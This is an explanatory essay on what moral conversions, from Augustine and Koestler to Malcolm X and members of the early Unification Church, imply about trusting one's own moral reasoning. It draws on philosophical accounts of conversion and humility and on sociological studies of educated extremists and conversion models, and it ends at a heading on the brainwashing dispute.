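# What Moral Conversion Shows About Trusting One's Own Reasoning

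## What is a moral conversion, and what is it supposed to show?

A moral conversion is a change in a person's moral outlook so large that the new view made no sense from within the old one. Most research on conversion concerns religion, and philosophers have written surprisingly little about the moral kind, as MacLaughlin (2009) observed in *A Typology of Moral Conversion*. Intelligent, well-educated people sometimes convert, some of them to views that contradict one another, and the change usually feels to them like seeing the truth. Moral conversion therefore bears on a general problem in epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, because it raises the question of how far anyone should trust their own moral reasoning.

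Suppose Ruth, an actuary who reasons carefully, thinks at thirty that capital punishment is barbaric. She knows the research on whether executions deter murder but considers it irrelevant, because she believes a state may never kill a prisoner. Then she takes a job in another city, makes friends with prosecutors and reads philosophers who hold that punishment should give offenders what they deserve. By thirty-five she argues in public that some murderers deserve to die and that sparing them wrongs their victims. She has learned no new facts about executions, but she says she used to mistake squeamishness for principle. Meanwhile Daniel, who is just as careful, has gone from supporting executions to condemning them, and he too says he now sees the issue more clearly.

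### What makes a change a conversion

Faulkner (2019), in *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion*, distinguishes a conversion like Ruth's from an ordinary change of opinion by a condition he calls prospective unintelligibility. A new way of thinking is prospectively unintelligible to a person at a given time if it yields a judgement that she can neither see to be true nor reason her way to from within her old way of thinking. "Unintelligible" is a strong word for this, since Ruth at thirty understood the sentence "some murderers deserve to die". But she could not make sense of how a decent person could believe it.

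Good reasoning can fail to reach the new judgement because it depends on the principles it starts from. For factual questions, Faulkner borrows the idea of deep disagreement from the philosopher Michael Lynch. Two people want to know how old the Earth is. One consults the Bible and the other the fossil record, and they get incompatible answers. They accept no further principle that would settle which method to use, and each can defend their own method only with an argument that already relies on it. However clever the person using the fossil record is, he cannot reason from his own principles to the conclusion that the Earth is 7,000 years old.

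Reasoning about practical questions starts from what a person cares about. Faulkner takes an example from *The Brothers Karamazov*, where the merchant Trifonov regularly borrows money from an army officer and repays it with interest, but keeps the last loan when the officer is about to lose his command. A man who weighs everything by his own advantage can work out that repayment keeps the loans coming. But if the officer had trusted him as a friend, that reasoning could not lead him to see the friend's dependence on him as a reason to repay. Greater intelligence would help Trifonov calculate his interests more exactly, but it is hard to see how that alone would give him the officer's reasons.

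Faulkner ties the condition to a particular person and time, which answers the objection that some future piece of evidence could always lead a person to the new outlook. What Ruth could not reach at thirty, a colleague might have reached in an afternoon. He also treats the condition as necessary but not sufficient. A conversion must also either be involuntary or make the old outlook as baffling to the convert as the new one was before. The biblical Saul, who set out to arrest the followers of Jesus and became the apostle Paul, meets all these conditions, and Faulkner ends by reserving the word "conversion" for cases like his. For the question of self-trust, though, prospective unintelligibility matters most, because a person who asks how far to rely on her present outlook is looking forward. A broader term, "moral shift", covers any change in what someone judges right or wrong, from a slightly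 different rating on a questionnaire to a conversion like Ruth's.

Becoming a believer also differs from joining a group. Some people join a church to marry, or a party to keep their jobs, without believing its doctrines, and others believe for years before they join anything. A survey of people's past and present affiliations therefore measures changes in membership, and cannot by itself establish that anyone's moral outlook changed.

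### Sudden and gradual, principle and fact

Faulkner thinks that most conversions grow out of a crisis in the old outlook and some acquaintance with a new one, and that they happen more slowly than Saul's, which is the popular picture of conversion. *On Radical Moral Change*, Liberti's doctoral dissertation, describes three kinds of conversion distinguished by the philosopher Richard Dees. In conversion by evolution, each step makes sense by the values the person holds when taking it. Dees's first example is his own life. At thirteen he read Tolstoy's essays on non-violence, and over a long period he moved from a religious Texan conservatism to what he describes as reflectively atheistic liberalism. In conversion by discovery, the new outlook explains the old one and its failures. In the feminist discussion groups of the 1960s and 1970s, for example, some women came to see their own marriages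 as demeaning but could still say why they had once thought them happy. In conversion by revelation, the break is complete. After joining the Nation of Islam, Malcolm X could no longer understand the man he had been when he sold drugs in Harlem.

Although gradual change might seem safer because the convert can check each step, they could have good reason to approve every step and still have poor grounds for confidence in the view they end up with. If they take ten steps, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of being sound, the probability that all ten are sound is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent.

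Some writers define moral conversion as a change for the better. Liberti reports that Kristján Kristjánsson, who studies what he calls epiphanic moral conversions, requires them to be abrupt and to make the person morally better. She objects that observers can judge the same conversion differently and that conversions for the worse are conceivable. Her objection is a good one, especially where self-trust is at stake. If only improvements count as conversions, then no convert is ever mistaken, and Ruth and Daniel can't find out whether they converted until they know which view of capital punishment is right.

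Changes in moral principle also differ from changes in the factual beliefs on which moral verdicts rest. Someone who condemns a product on learning that its manufacture poisons a river has applied an old principle to new information. MacLaughlin does not count this as moral conversion. He does count the case of someone who has never thought about environmental damage, starts to treat it as a reason, and then has to revise one habit after another. Real cases can involve both kinds of change. MacLaughlin's own example is Donald Gelpi, who grew up in New Orleans believing that black people were inferior to white people. His Jesuit teachers attacked the belief from the time he entered high school, and he gave it up after resisting for two years. It was partly a belief about facts, and it was false. But Gelpi also stopped accepting his society's conventional morality on its own authority, and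 MacLaughlin identifies the conversion with that change of standard. The distinction affects what a case can prove, because a person misled by false information has reason to check her information, whereas Ruth, whose factual beliefs stayed the same, has nothing so definite to check.

### Humility and ability

Intellectual humility means recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and reasoning and giving them their proper weight. In *Recent work on intellectual humility*, Ballantyne says it is commonly viewed as a mindset, disposition or personality trait that guides how people react to evidence. Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015), in *Intellectual Humility*, propose that humble people attend to their intellectual limitations and own them. Church and Barrett, in *Intellectual Humility*, criticise that account and define the humble person as someone who accurately tracks how much standing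 her beliefs have, as far as she can tell without being at fault, which places her between arrogance and diffidence. The two definitions differ over someone who knows every weakness in her thinking but none of its strengths, because she attends well to her limitations but still misjudges her beliefs.

Psychologists have a quarrel of their own about breadth. A review by Mark Leary for the John Templeton Foundation (2018) favours a narrow definition: recognising that a particular belief may be wrong, with due attention to gaps in the evidence and to one's own limits in gathering and weighing it. Other definitions add low defensiveness, appreciation of other people's intellectual strengths or a concern for others. Leary treats these as things that tend to accompany humility. The narrow version has a practical advantage, because on a broad one an agreeable person might score as humble without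 ever doubting a belief. (The scales that psychologists use to measure humility inherit the dispute.)

Reasoning ability is skill at drawing correct conclusions, and researchers measure it in several ways:

- Intelligence tests cover the widest ground. Some items, such as completing a pattern of shapes, call for abstract reasoning on unfamiliar material; others, such as vocabulary, draw on what a person has already learned.
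- Numeracy tests measure skill with percentages, probabilities and risks.
- Reflection tests measure whether people stop to check an answer that springs to mind. In the best-known item a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think at once of ten cents for the ball; the right answer is five.

When researchers have no test scores, they often use education instead, which is a weaker guide because years of schooling also depend on money and opportunity. All these tests use questions with agreed answers, which contested moral questions lack, so a high score is at best indirect evidence of skill in moral reasoning.

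### The argument for trusting oneself less

Cases like Ruth's and Daniel's suggest an argument about everybody else:

1. Able reasoners undergo drastic moral shifts.
2. Some of these shifts must end in error, since they run in opposite directions.
3. From the inside, the mistaken shifts feel like insight.
4. I have no special reason to think myself exempt.
5. So I should trust my own moral reasoning less than it feels to deserve.

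Biographies can establish premise 1, that able reasoners shift drastically, if they document both the person's ability and a change in what that person believed. Researchers have to question the same people repeatedly over years to learn how common such shifts are, which biographies cannot show.

Premise 2, that some shifts end in error, rests mostly on logic. Suppose that a hundred people convert on whether the state may execute murderers, seventy from yes to no and thirty from no to yes. Thirty of them have ended in error if the right answer is no, and seventy if it is yes, so at least thirty are wrong either way. This minimum rises as the two groups become more equal, up to half of all converts, and falls to zero if everyone moves the same way. When everyone does move the same way, that can even look like evidence for the view they adopt. Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance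 of Mind-Changing*, retells an ancient story in which someone asked the sceptic Arcesilaus why pupils of every other school went over to Epicurus while no Epicurean ever left. Arcesilaus replied that a man can become a eunuch but a eunuch cannot become a man. Similarly, people may fail to return from a view because it has changed them, whether or not it is true.

The argument also depends on the assumption that the opposed judgements really conflict and that at least one of them is mistaken. Someone who denies that moral judgements can be true or false will not accept this. Faulkner does not deny that they can be, but holds that two ways of thinking can both be respectable even if no reasoning leads from one to the other. This is plausible for two conceptions of a good life, but much less so for capital punishment, where Ruth says that the state may execute people and Daniel says that it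 may not.

Evidence for premise 3, that mistaken shifts feel like insight, comes from converts' reports and from experiments that compare people's confidence in their reasoning with its actual quality. The reports are fairly uniform. Faulkner notes that converts by revelation believe they see the world correctly, and Liberti expects nearly every convert to feel on the right path at last. If converts in both directions feel this way, Ruth cannot tell from the feeling which of them is right. The feeling might still be some evidence if sound conversions produced it more often or more strongly than mistaken ones. Only experiments in which the researcher knows the right answer can test this.

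To assess premise 4, that I have no special reason to think myself exempt, we have to compare people. In *Religious conversion, transformative experience, and disagreement*, De Cruz imagines two atheist philosophers, Miguel and Catherine, who have been friends since graduate school. Both know the arguments about God and agree that the arguments against are stronger. Miguel regards Catherine as his epistemic peer, someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as he is. If Catherine converted, Miguel could hardly explain it by saying that she had never been a careful thinker.

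A convert may also claim exemption on the grounds that she plainly does not hold her view just because her parents taught it to her. DiPaolo (2020), in *Conversion, Causes, and Closed-Mindedness*, accepts this defence for a certain kind of convert, but argues that having once proved her openness may make her feel entitled to stop listening. He compares this with moral self-licensing, in which people who have behaved well allow themselves to behave worse.

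The most obvious ground for exemption is reasoning ability, but the claim that ability "fails to protect" people can mean three different things. Suppose that 20 per cent of average reasoners fall into some drastic moral error during their lives. If 5 per cent of very able reasoners do, ability gives considerable but incomplete protection. If 20 per cent do, it gives none. If 30 per cent do, it makes things worse, perhaps because clever people are better at defending what they already want to believe. One well-documented case of a brilliant person in grave moral error proves that protection is incomplete, but proving that ability gives no protection or makes things worse requires a comparison group, however many such cases there are. The comparison must count errors, not just changes of mind, because able people might change their minds more often than others and still be wrong less often.

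The argument requires only the weakest of these claims, but its strength depends on which of them is true. If an able reasoner's risk is 5 per cent and other people's is 20 per cent, she has some reason to think herself exempt.

The last step, from premises 1 to 4 to lower self-trust, is more a philosophical question than an experimental one. It treats facts about converts as higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's thinking on a question is rather than evidence about the question itself. It also leaves open how much one should lower one's trust. On Church and Barrett's definition of humility, the answer could be not at all, because a person who lowers her confidence in moral beliefs that have excellent grounds is diffident rather than humble.

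Woodard reads the same facts more hopefully. She describes a genuine change of mind as a second look that corrects faults in the first. Learning that someone has changed her mind is therefore some evidence that she has considered the question longer, with more information or a more open mind. Woodard allows that this evidence is defeasible, and that changes produced by indoctrination or social pressure don't deserve the same credit. She remarks that a bump on the head may alter a person's beliefs without changing her mind. Faulkner similarly likens the cause of conversion by revelation to a blow to the head. Ruth's new books could have given her the second look that Woodard describes, or her new friends could have altered her beliefs more as a blow would. Ruth remembers only that she came to see the point, so she may be unable to say which happened.

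## Do highly able reasoners really undergo drastic moral changes?

Some highly able reasoners do undergo drastic moral changes. Augustine of Hippo, the novelist Arthur Koestler, the blogger Leah Libresco and the black nationalist Malcolm X all described their own conversions in detail, though their accounts differ a good deal in what they can prove. The four moved in different directions, and three changed their outlook more than once.

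### Augustine and Honoratus

Augustine (354–430), one of the most influential theologians in Christian history, was raised as a Catholic and became the leading student in his school of rhetoric at Carthage. At about nineteen he joined the Manichaeans, followers of the third-century prophet Mani, who taught that light and darkness are at war in the world and that particles of God are trapped in matter. He stayed for nearly nine years and won over his friend Honoratus, who had loathed the sect and listened only because Augustine pressed him. In about 391, Augustine, now a Catholic priest, wrote *On the Profit of Believing* to try to persuade Honoratus to leave the sect.

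Both men had joined because the Manichaeans appealed to reason. Catholics told people to believe first and understand later, whereas the Manichaeans promised to lead them to God by "pure and simple reason" and to explain every belief before asking them to accept it. Augustine describes himself at that age as proud, talkative and scornful of old wives' fables, so the offer suited him.

The sect also changed what he thought right and wrong. In New Advent's *The Confessions (Book III)*, part of the autobiography he wrote between 397 and 401, Augustine admits that he used to condemn the patriarchs of the Old Testament for having many wives, killing men and sacrificing animals. He also believed that the fruits of the earth deserved more mercy than people did. He thought a fig held particles of God that were freed only if one of the sect's saints ate it, so giving the fig to a hungry outsider was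 like sending it to execution. He also became easier on himself. In the fifth book of *The Confessions of St. Augustin In Thirteen Books*, he recalls thinking that some other nature inside him sinned when he did wrong, and he says that being free from blame gratified his pride.

As a Catholic he reversed all three verdicts, but for different kinds of reason. He dropped his verdict on the fig because he no longer believed that God was inside it, and his principles about feeding the hungry need not have changed. He changed his verdict on the patriarchs because he adopted a new principle, that God's law stays the same but requires different conduct in different ages. Men of Abraham's time could therefore rightly do things that it later forbade. He compares this to the way a poet follows a single art of verse but has to place the feet differently in different metres.

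Augustine gives Honoratus several reasons for leaving the Manichaeans. They were better at refuting other people than at proving anything themselves, and he had since learned how easily any moderately educated man can attack the errors of the unlearned. They had promised that a famous teacher, Faustus, would clear up every difficulty, but Faustus turned out to be like the rest of them, only more eloquent. After moving to Italy, Augustine often came close to agreeing with the sceptics of the Academy that nobody could find the truth. Then he heard the bishop of Milan discuss the Old Testament, and he came to think it rash to have learned about the book from its enemies, since nobody, he says, would choose an enemy of Aristotle to explain Aristotle.

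Honoratus could easily object to Augustine's warning against the Manichaeans, because Augustine had recommended them to him in the first place. De Cruz, quoting the scholar F. B. A. Asiedu, points out that Honoratus would have had to believe that Augustine had not been misled a second time. She thinks Augustine handled this well, because he offered arguments about scripture and testimony that Honoratus could examine, and did not cite his own conversion as evidence. She also thinks that Augustine's new beliefs had more sophisticated grounds than his old ones, even if he was not justified in thinking them correct. But the young Augustine would have said the same of his Manichaean beliefs when he left the Catholics, because he believed he was exchanging fables for reason. He later wrote that while he was retreating from the truth, "I appeared to myself to be going towards it".

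Honoratus may have followed Augustine back. Augustine's Benedictine editors thought he had, if he was the Honoratus who wrote to Augustine from Carthage in about 412.

### Into communism and out again

In 1949 six well-known writers published essays in *The God That Failed* on how they had come to support communism and why they stopped. Arthur Koestler, Ignazio Silone and Richard Wright had belonged to communist parties for some time, while André Gide, Louis Fischer and Stephen Spender never joined or joined only briefly, according to the Helen Suzman Foundation's brief of the same title.

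Koestler became a communist in 1931. He was a science journalist who had been writing about the new quantum physics, and a few years earlier he had been an ardent Zionist. By his own account, he grew tired of physics, began to read Marx, Engels and Lenin, and fell in love with the Soviet Five Year Plan, without comparing communism with the alternatives and ruling them out.

The next year he travelled to Kharkov, then the capital of Soviet Ukraine, during the famine now called the Holodomor. In a passage of his memoirs quoted in Understanding Society's *Koestler's observations of Soviet totalitarianism* (2022), he recalls that his whole idea of the country came from Soviet propaganda, and that he imagined it as a kind of super-America. At every station he saw crowds of peasants in rags holding out icons. He says a newcomer slowly learned to regard the Soviet present as a fiction, a membrane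 stretched between the past and the future. In his 1949 essay, Koestler adds how he judged the peasants morally. People told him that the beggars were kulaks, better-off peasants who had resisted the collectivisation of land, and he accepted that they were enemies of the people who would rather beg than work.

He left the party in 1938, after Franco's forces had imprisoned him under threat of execution during the Spanish Civil War. He says he concluded in prison that the end justifies the means only within narrow limits, that one cannot treat human beings as units in a political sum, and that charity is not a petty-bourgeois sentiment. These are changes of principle. By 1938 he also knew far more about the Soviet Union than he had in 1931, but a man who still believed that a better future could justify any amount of present suffering might have learned the same facts and stayed.

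Another contributor to the book compared his pro-Soviet attitude to religious conviction, and to the kind of personal affection that "defies a mountain of evidence". Such remarks suggest that these writers had the ability to see what was wrong. Koestler evidently used his intelligence to fit the starving peasants into his existing outlook.

People who join a movement and later leave it also provide a simpler proof of error than Ruth and Daniel do. Ruth and Daniel moved in opposite directions, so at least one of them is wrong, but each can hope it is the other. Koestler accepted the principle that the end justifies the means and later rejected it, so this clever man made a serious moral mistake at one time or the other. The same holds for Augustine and the patriarchs. Not every change of allegiance proves a mistake, because a movement can itself become worse. Someone could consistently have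 supported the Soviet government at one time and opposed it at another.

### Libresco's argument about morality

Leah Libresco, a Yale graduate who wrote a blog about atheism, announced in 2012 that she was becoming a Catholic. She explained why in a post on the religion website Patheos (2013). As an atheist she had been a virtue ethicist, someone who thinks about morality mainly in terms of good and bad character, and she believed that moral truths were as objective as mathematical ones. Her friends had told her for years that this philosophy was unstable and that she might as well convert. She agreed that parts of Catholicism fitted the moral beliefs she was surest of, but she refused to convert for the sake of consistency while she thought Catholicism was false.

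On the night before Palm Sunday, after a debate at her old university, a Christian friend asked her how human beings come to know the moral law. She could explain how people come to know mathematics, but not morality. In mathematics, they notice what two chairs have in common with two houses, form the idea of two, and build up the rest from the natural numbers. She had heard evolutionary explanations of morality, but thought the people who gave them usually misunderstood evolution, moral philosophy, or both. When her friend insisted on a best guess, she said, "I guess Morality just loves me or something", asked for a moment to decide whether she believed it, and found that she did. She now thought the moral law was a person as well as a truth. She waited about a month and a half before announcing this, partly to make sure she really believed it.

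Libresco reasoned carefully and her conversion was drastic, but it is a doubtful example of a moral conversion. In her post, she reports hardly any change in what she judged right or wrong, and says she was still confused about the Church's teaching on homosexuality. She changed her mind about what morality is and how people know about it. She also reached her new view from premises she already held, so it does not seem to have been prospectively unintelligible to her, in Faulkner's sense, as the defence of executions was to Ruth. Further changes might well follow, because a person who accepts a church's moral authority has a reason to accept verdicts she would not have reached alone.

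Most of her atheist friends stopped agreeing with her argument two or three steps before the end, at the claim that morality is objective and independent of human beings. One of them conceded that it would probably convince "a weird quasi-Platonist virtue ethicist". They could reject her conclusion without finding an error in her reasoning because they rejected one of the beliefs she started with.

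### Malcolm X after Mecca

Malcolm X left school at fifteen, educated himself in prison and became one of the most formidable debaters in the United States. As a minister of the Nation of Islam, he taught that white people were devils and that black Americans should live apart from them. In 1964, soon after breaking with the Nation, he made the pilgrimage to Mecca. May's *What can we learn from those who have a moral change of heart?* reports that he saw there a "spirit of unity" among Muslims of different ethnicities, and quotes him saying that the experience "forced me to rearrange much of my thought-patterns previously held".

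May says that the pilgrimage encouraged Malcolm X to abandon an ideology of violence and separatism. But he continued to defend black Americans' right to armed self-defence after he came home, so the claim about violence needs qualifying. The clearest change was that he stopped condemning white people as a race and began to judge them by what they did.

This was partly a change of factual belief, like Donald Gelpi's. Malcolm X had thought that every white person was wicked by nature, and then he lived for some weeks among white people who treated him as a brother, which was evidence against that belief. May thinks, however, that he must already have heard about races living together, and that seeing it affected him differently. If so, information he had had for years began to influence his views only after the pilgrimage. His earlier entry into the Nation of Islam, which Richard Dees classes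 as a conversion by revelation, had also felt like an awakening, but by 1964 he regarded much of what he had learned from it as false.

### Graduates in violent movements

Four biographies cannot show whether educated people are more or less likely than others to adopt an extreme outlook. To study that question, the sociologists Gambetta and Hertog (2009), in *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, of 30 nationalities. They could find the education level of 284 of these men, of whom 196 (69 per cent) had at least begun a university course. In the Arab world in the 1980s, when many of these men reached student age, only about 12 per cent of young people enrolled in higher education.

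Of the 178 militants whose subject Gambetta and Hertog could identify, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering, the most common subject. Islamic studies came second with 34. Engineering students made up about 18 per cent of male students in the countries for which they had enrolment figures, so the odds that a university-educated militant was an engineer were about three and a half times what one would expect from the student population.

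They also gathered figures on other movements, with smaller numbers and more gaps:

| Group | Members listed | Education known | Attended university | Engineers among those whose subject is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Islamists, Muslim world | 404 | 284 | 196 | 78 of 178 |
| Violent Islamists, Western countries | 265 | 54 | 33 | 13 of 22 |
| Italian radical left | 67 | 34 | 16 | 1 of 16 |
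| German and Austrian far right | 287 | not reported | 29 | 6 of 29 |

The Western row does not fit a simple link between education and extremism. Only 33 of the 265 Islamists in the Western sample, about 12 per cent, were known to have any university education, although university attendance is much higher in Western countries than in the Arab world. Gambetta and Hertog suspect that most of those with no recorded education had never been to university, because reporters covered their cases closely and the men whose jobs are known had non-professional ones. The militants in South-East Asia also had less education than those elsewhere in the main sample. So graduates are heavily over-represented in some violent movements but scarce in others with much the same ideology.

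The subjects extremists studied also differ by ideology. In their later book *Engineers of jihad*, Gambetta and Hertog report that engineers are absent from left-wing extremism, where students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent. Humanities students are a minority among jihadists, for example, but some joined the Red Brigades. It would be hard to argue from this that either kind of training protects people from extremism in general.

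These counts record only what people studied and which group they joined, so they don't show that anyone's moral views changed. A man may join a violent group because it already suits him, as Gambetta and Hertog's own explanation partly implies. They argue that engineering attracts a disproportionate number of people who like clear answers and an ordered society, and that the same disposition can make radical Islamism attractive. In a 1984 American survey, 46 per cent of male academics in engineering called themselves both conservative and religious, compared with 11 per cent in the social sciences. Undergraduates showed a similar pattern even in their first semesters, before the training could have had much effect. If a similar disposition led some engineers to jihad, they were partly acting on convictions they already held.

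The other half of the explanation is frustrated ambition. In The Washington Post, Gambetta and Hertog point to Saudi Arabia, where engineers had consistently good job prospects and are not over-represented among extremists. Disappointment might change a person's moral outlook or only give him a motive to act on the outlook he already had, and we cannot tell which from a list of degrees.

Two examples from the twentieth century raise the same difficulty. Many leaders of the SS security service held doctorates, often in law, and trained scientists made the sarin that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Both groups show that highly educated people can commit mass murder. But many of the SS men had belonged to radical nationalist circles as students, long before they organised any killing, so they seem to have acted on convictions they already held. Ikuo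 Hayashi, one of the men who released the sarin, is a better candidate for a conversion, because he had worked as a heart surgeon before he joined the sect.

### How the cases were chosen

Every contributor to *The God That Failed* was chosen because he was famous and had abandoned communism. The editor, Richard Crossman, did not invite writers who had remained loyal, or writers who had considered communism in 1931 and rejected it. May chose his examples to show that experience can open people's minds. He describes George Wallace, the segregationist governor of Alabama who later asked black Americans for forgiveness, and Rob Portman, a Republican senator who came to support same-sex marriage after learning that his son was gay. Most of May's readers will think that both men improved. He warns that powerful experiences turn other people into racists or zealots, but he names none of them.

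Despite this kind of selection, we can still tell that able converts exist, but not how common they are. If forty brilliant converts publish memoirs, they might be forty out of eighty brilliant people who considered the same doctrine, or forty out of eighty thousand, and the memoirs would read the same either way.

The converts also wrote these accounts after they had changed their minds. *Moving away from Communism*, a study of Koestler's disillusionment, notes that he wrote his memoirs some ten years after the events and described his attraction to communism in religious language. Augustine wrote the *Confessions* more than twenty years after he had joined the Manichaeans, and by then he regarded them as bird-catchers who had snared him. Both men had a reason to make their younger selves look more deluded than they were. Libresco wrote within months of changing her mind, so her account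 is less likely to be distorted in this way, though she too wrote as a convert. These writers are more trustworthy about what they once believed than about what caused the change, especially where they admit something embarrassing, as Augustine did when he reminded Honoratus of having led him astray.

Education is a weak measure of reasoning ability, partly because it misses able people without degrees, such as Malcolm X. It is probably a better measure for the Middle Eastern engineers than for most graduates, because engineering faculties in the region had high entry requirements, and Gambetta and Hertog treat admission as a strong sign of talent.

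Some groups also look for educated recruits. Under Al-Qaeda's constitution of the late 1980s, members should ideally have a college degree, and a training manual for jihadists listed intelligence among the qualities to look for. A British intelligence dossier described recruiters who went to campuses to find students with technical qualifications. Selective recruiting can fill a movement with graduates even if graduates are no easier to persuade than other people. If recruiters approach nine students for every labourer, and one person in a hundred agrees in each group, nine out of ten recruits will be students.

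Gambetta and Hertog reject one version of this explanation, that groups chose engineers for their technical skill. They found no evidence that groups did this, most attacks needed little expertise, and many engineers in Hamas held non-technical management posts. These are good reasons to doubt that bomb-making accounts for the number of engineers, but they do much less to explain why there were so many graduates of every kind.

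Missing records could also inflate the 69 per cent figure, since leaders leave more traces than foot soldiers and may have had more schooling. But even if none of the 120 men whose education is unknown went to university, the share would still be 48.5 per cent, about four times the Arab enrolment rate. Missing records alone are therefore unlikely to explain the over-representation in that sample.

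Graduates can make up a large share of militants even when very few graduates become militants. In a hypothetical country of ten million men, 12 per cent are graduates, and 690 of the country's thousand militants are graduates. About one graduate in 1,700 is then a militant, compared with one in 28,000 of the other men. The graduates' risk is some sixteen times higher, but more than 99.9 per cent of them never join. Gambetta and Hertog make the same point about engineers, only a minuscule fraction of whom became militants.

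## What causes people to convert?

Sociologists and psychologists mostly attribute conversion to unmet needs and friendship with people who already hold the new outlook, and they usually give argument a smaller role. Nearly all their evidence concerns people who joined religious groups, often small and unpopular ones, and Snow and Machalek (1983) warn that researchers often count every member as a convert for convenience. The research therefore bears on moral conversion only indirectly, but it is the best available evidence about how people come to believe things they would once have dismissed.

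### James and the divided self

The philosopher and psychologist William James gave an early and influential account of conversion in *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902). He thought conversion begins in a divided self, a person who wants incompatible things and feels wrong and unhappy as a result. One of his examples was Augustine, who wanted to be chaste but kept putting it off. The division ends when a group of ideas moves from the edge of the person's mind to the centre and organises the rest. James suggested that these ideas can develop unconsciously for a long time. The convert then notices only the last moment, so the change seems to come suddenly and from outside.

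James did not think this process always led towards religion. One of his cases was a man who had been miserably in love for two years. On his way to work one morning he turned round, went home, destroyed the woman's letters and felt free of her from then on. James also allowed that a divided person could become whole by losing his faith, or by giving up his moral scruples and doing as he liked. If he was right, the relief converts feel is good evidence that an inner conflict has ended, but they might have felt the same relief if the other side had won.

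William James relied heavily on written testimonies and deliberately chose extreme ones. According to De Cruz, Saul's story shaped how early psychologists such as James thought about conversion, but later research supports Faulkner's view that most conversions are gradual, even among born-again Christians. Zinnbauer and Pargament (1998) describe a similar change among researchers, who came to see converts more as active, rational searchers and less as people overwhelmed by an experience.

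### The Lofland–Stark model

James said little about the people around the convert, but they are central to the best-known sociological model of conversion. Lofland and Stark developed that model in *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) from their observations of a small religious group on the American West Coast. Its members followed the Korean prophet Sun Myung Moon and expected God to restore the world to the condition of Eden by 1967. The group later became famous as Moon's Unification Church, whose members outsiders called Moonies. Most converts lived together, gave their wages to a common fund and spent their spare time looking for recruits, and two women had left their husbands and children.

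By mid-1963 the group had 21 American converts, and Lofland and Stark had full information on 15 of them. They concluded that a person had to meet seven conditions to become a fully committed member:

1. The person feels an acute and lasting gap between life as it is and life as it ought to be. Elmer, who worked in a plywood factory, wanted to be a man of learning and an inventor, but he had dropped out of two colleges after a semester at each.
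2. The person understands such problems in religious terms, and not in psychiatric or political ones. One former soldier went back and forth between the group's headquarters and the psychiatric ward of a veterans' hospital because he could never decide which explanation to accept.
3. The person finds the ordinary churches inadequate and starts looking elsewhere. One man attended a Religious Science service in the morning and a fundamentalist one in the evening.
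4. The person meets the group at a turning point, when old commitments have ended or are about to end. One convert had just failed the qualifying examinations for his doctorate, and another had just left high school.
5. The person becomes attached to one or more members, or already has a friend among them.
6. The person has no close ties outside the group, or has them with people who do not interfere. A German immigrant avoided telling his mother about the group until months after he had accepted its doctrine. She disowned him.
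7. The person spends time with committed members every day. Lofland and Stark thought that the other six conditions were enough to make someone profess the doctrine sincerely, but that only this one led people to give their lives to it.

The fifth condition matters most for the question of self-trust, because these people generally became attached to members before they believed the doctrine. Lofland and Stark describe the last stage of conversion as "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends". Miss Lee, the missionary who brought the doctrine to America, had been a professor of social welfare in Seoul. She recalled feeling full of life among the prophet's followers while she still could not agree with their message intellectually. Lester, the most intellectual of the American converts, had won a Woodrow Wilson fellowship for graduate study in linguistics. Some weeks after turning his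 life over to Miss Lee, he told an observer that he had not entirely reconciled the doctrine with his intellect, but that she kept answering his questions and he was beginning "to close the holes I have found in it".

Attachments could also lead people to leave. A newly married student began to accept the doctrine as he grew close to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife tried to believe it and could not. One night he rushed in before a prayer meeting and announced in tears that he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. He seems to have left because of his wife, since he stopped believing completely only months later.

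The recruits could convert without agreeing with much of the doctrine beforehand. All of them already believed that spirits intervene in the world and that everything exists for a purpose. But most had only a vague idea of a coming New Age and began to expect an imminent apocalypse when they converted.

### Testing the model

Lofland and Stark looked for what converts had in common but had no matched group of non-converts. They admitted that many people probably endure worse problems than the converts did, and suggested that the converts had felt theirs more acutely and for longer.

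In 1977, Max Heirich compared Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement with a matched group who had not. Greil and Rudy (1984) report in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion?* that many of the converts described a period of great stress, but the non-converts described about as much. If stress was equally common in both groups, it cannot explain why only one group converted. It might still be necessary for conversion, but it does not help predict who will convert.

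Some evidence does link distress to conversion. Marc Galanter, a psychiatrist, measured people's distress during a Unification Church workshop instead of asking them to recall it later. Those attending scored lower on a scale of well-being than a matched group of outsiders. Most other researchers relied on what converts said afterwards, as readers of Augustine and Koestler do. These accounts can mislead, because a convert may call something a turning point only because she converted around that time. Greil and Rudy trust converts' memories of events, such as a move to a new city, more than their memories of feelings.

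Greil and Rudy compared ten studies of different groups, including Hare Krishna, a UFO cult and the original Unification Church. Bonds with members were important in eight of the ten. Converts had been religious seekers in six, and weak or absent outside ties mattered in six. Seeking and weak outside ties were typical of groups that the public distrusted and that required people to give up their former lives. In groups whose members kept their jobs and families, people could hear of the group through friends without searching for it, and had less need to break with anyone.

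They also describe intensive contact or involvement as important in all ten groups, but the evidence for this is a little weaker than it sounds. Their table records no evidence of it for the Mormons, and the UFO cult demanded great commitment from its members but discouraged much interaction between them. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, also compared the model with the experience of American converts to Nichiren Shoshu Buddhism, and found that intensive contact was the only one of its seven conditions that seemed essential.

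People who join a group naturally spend a lot of time with it, so contact explains conversion only if it comes before commitment. In the original study, contact came first. Five of Miss Lee's early recruits had professed belief for many months without doing much about it, and they became fully committed only after she moved in with two of them, near the other three.

In *Religious Conversion of Adolescents*, Kox, Meeus and 't Hart (1991) tested the model on 92 young people in the Netherlands. They judged it a fairly adequate list of the conditions for conversion but an inadequate account of the process. The groups attracted these adolescents by offering a satisfying circle of friends and a new perspective on life that freed them from being trapped in their own problems. These are good reasons to join a group, but they don't have much to do with whether its beliefs are true.

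Youth itself is a poor explanation for conversion. In the 1970s, many researchers thought new religions attracted people mainly because of the crises of adolescence, but *The Youth-Crisis Model of Conversion* (2014) reports that the age of new converts rose gradually over time in six of the seven new religions it examined.

### The brainwashing dispute

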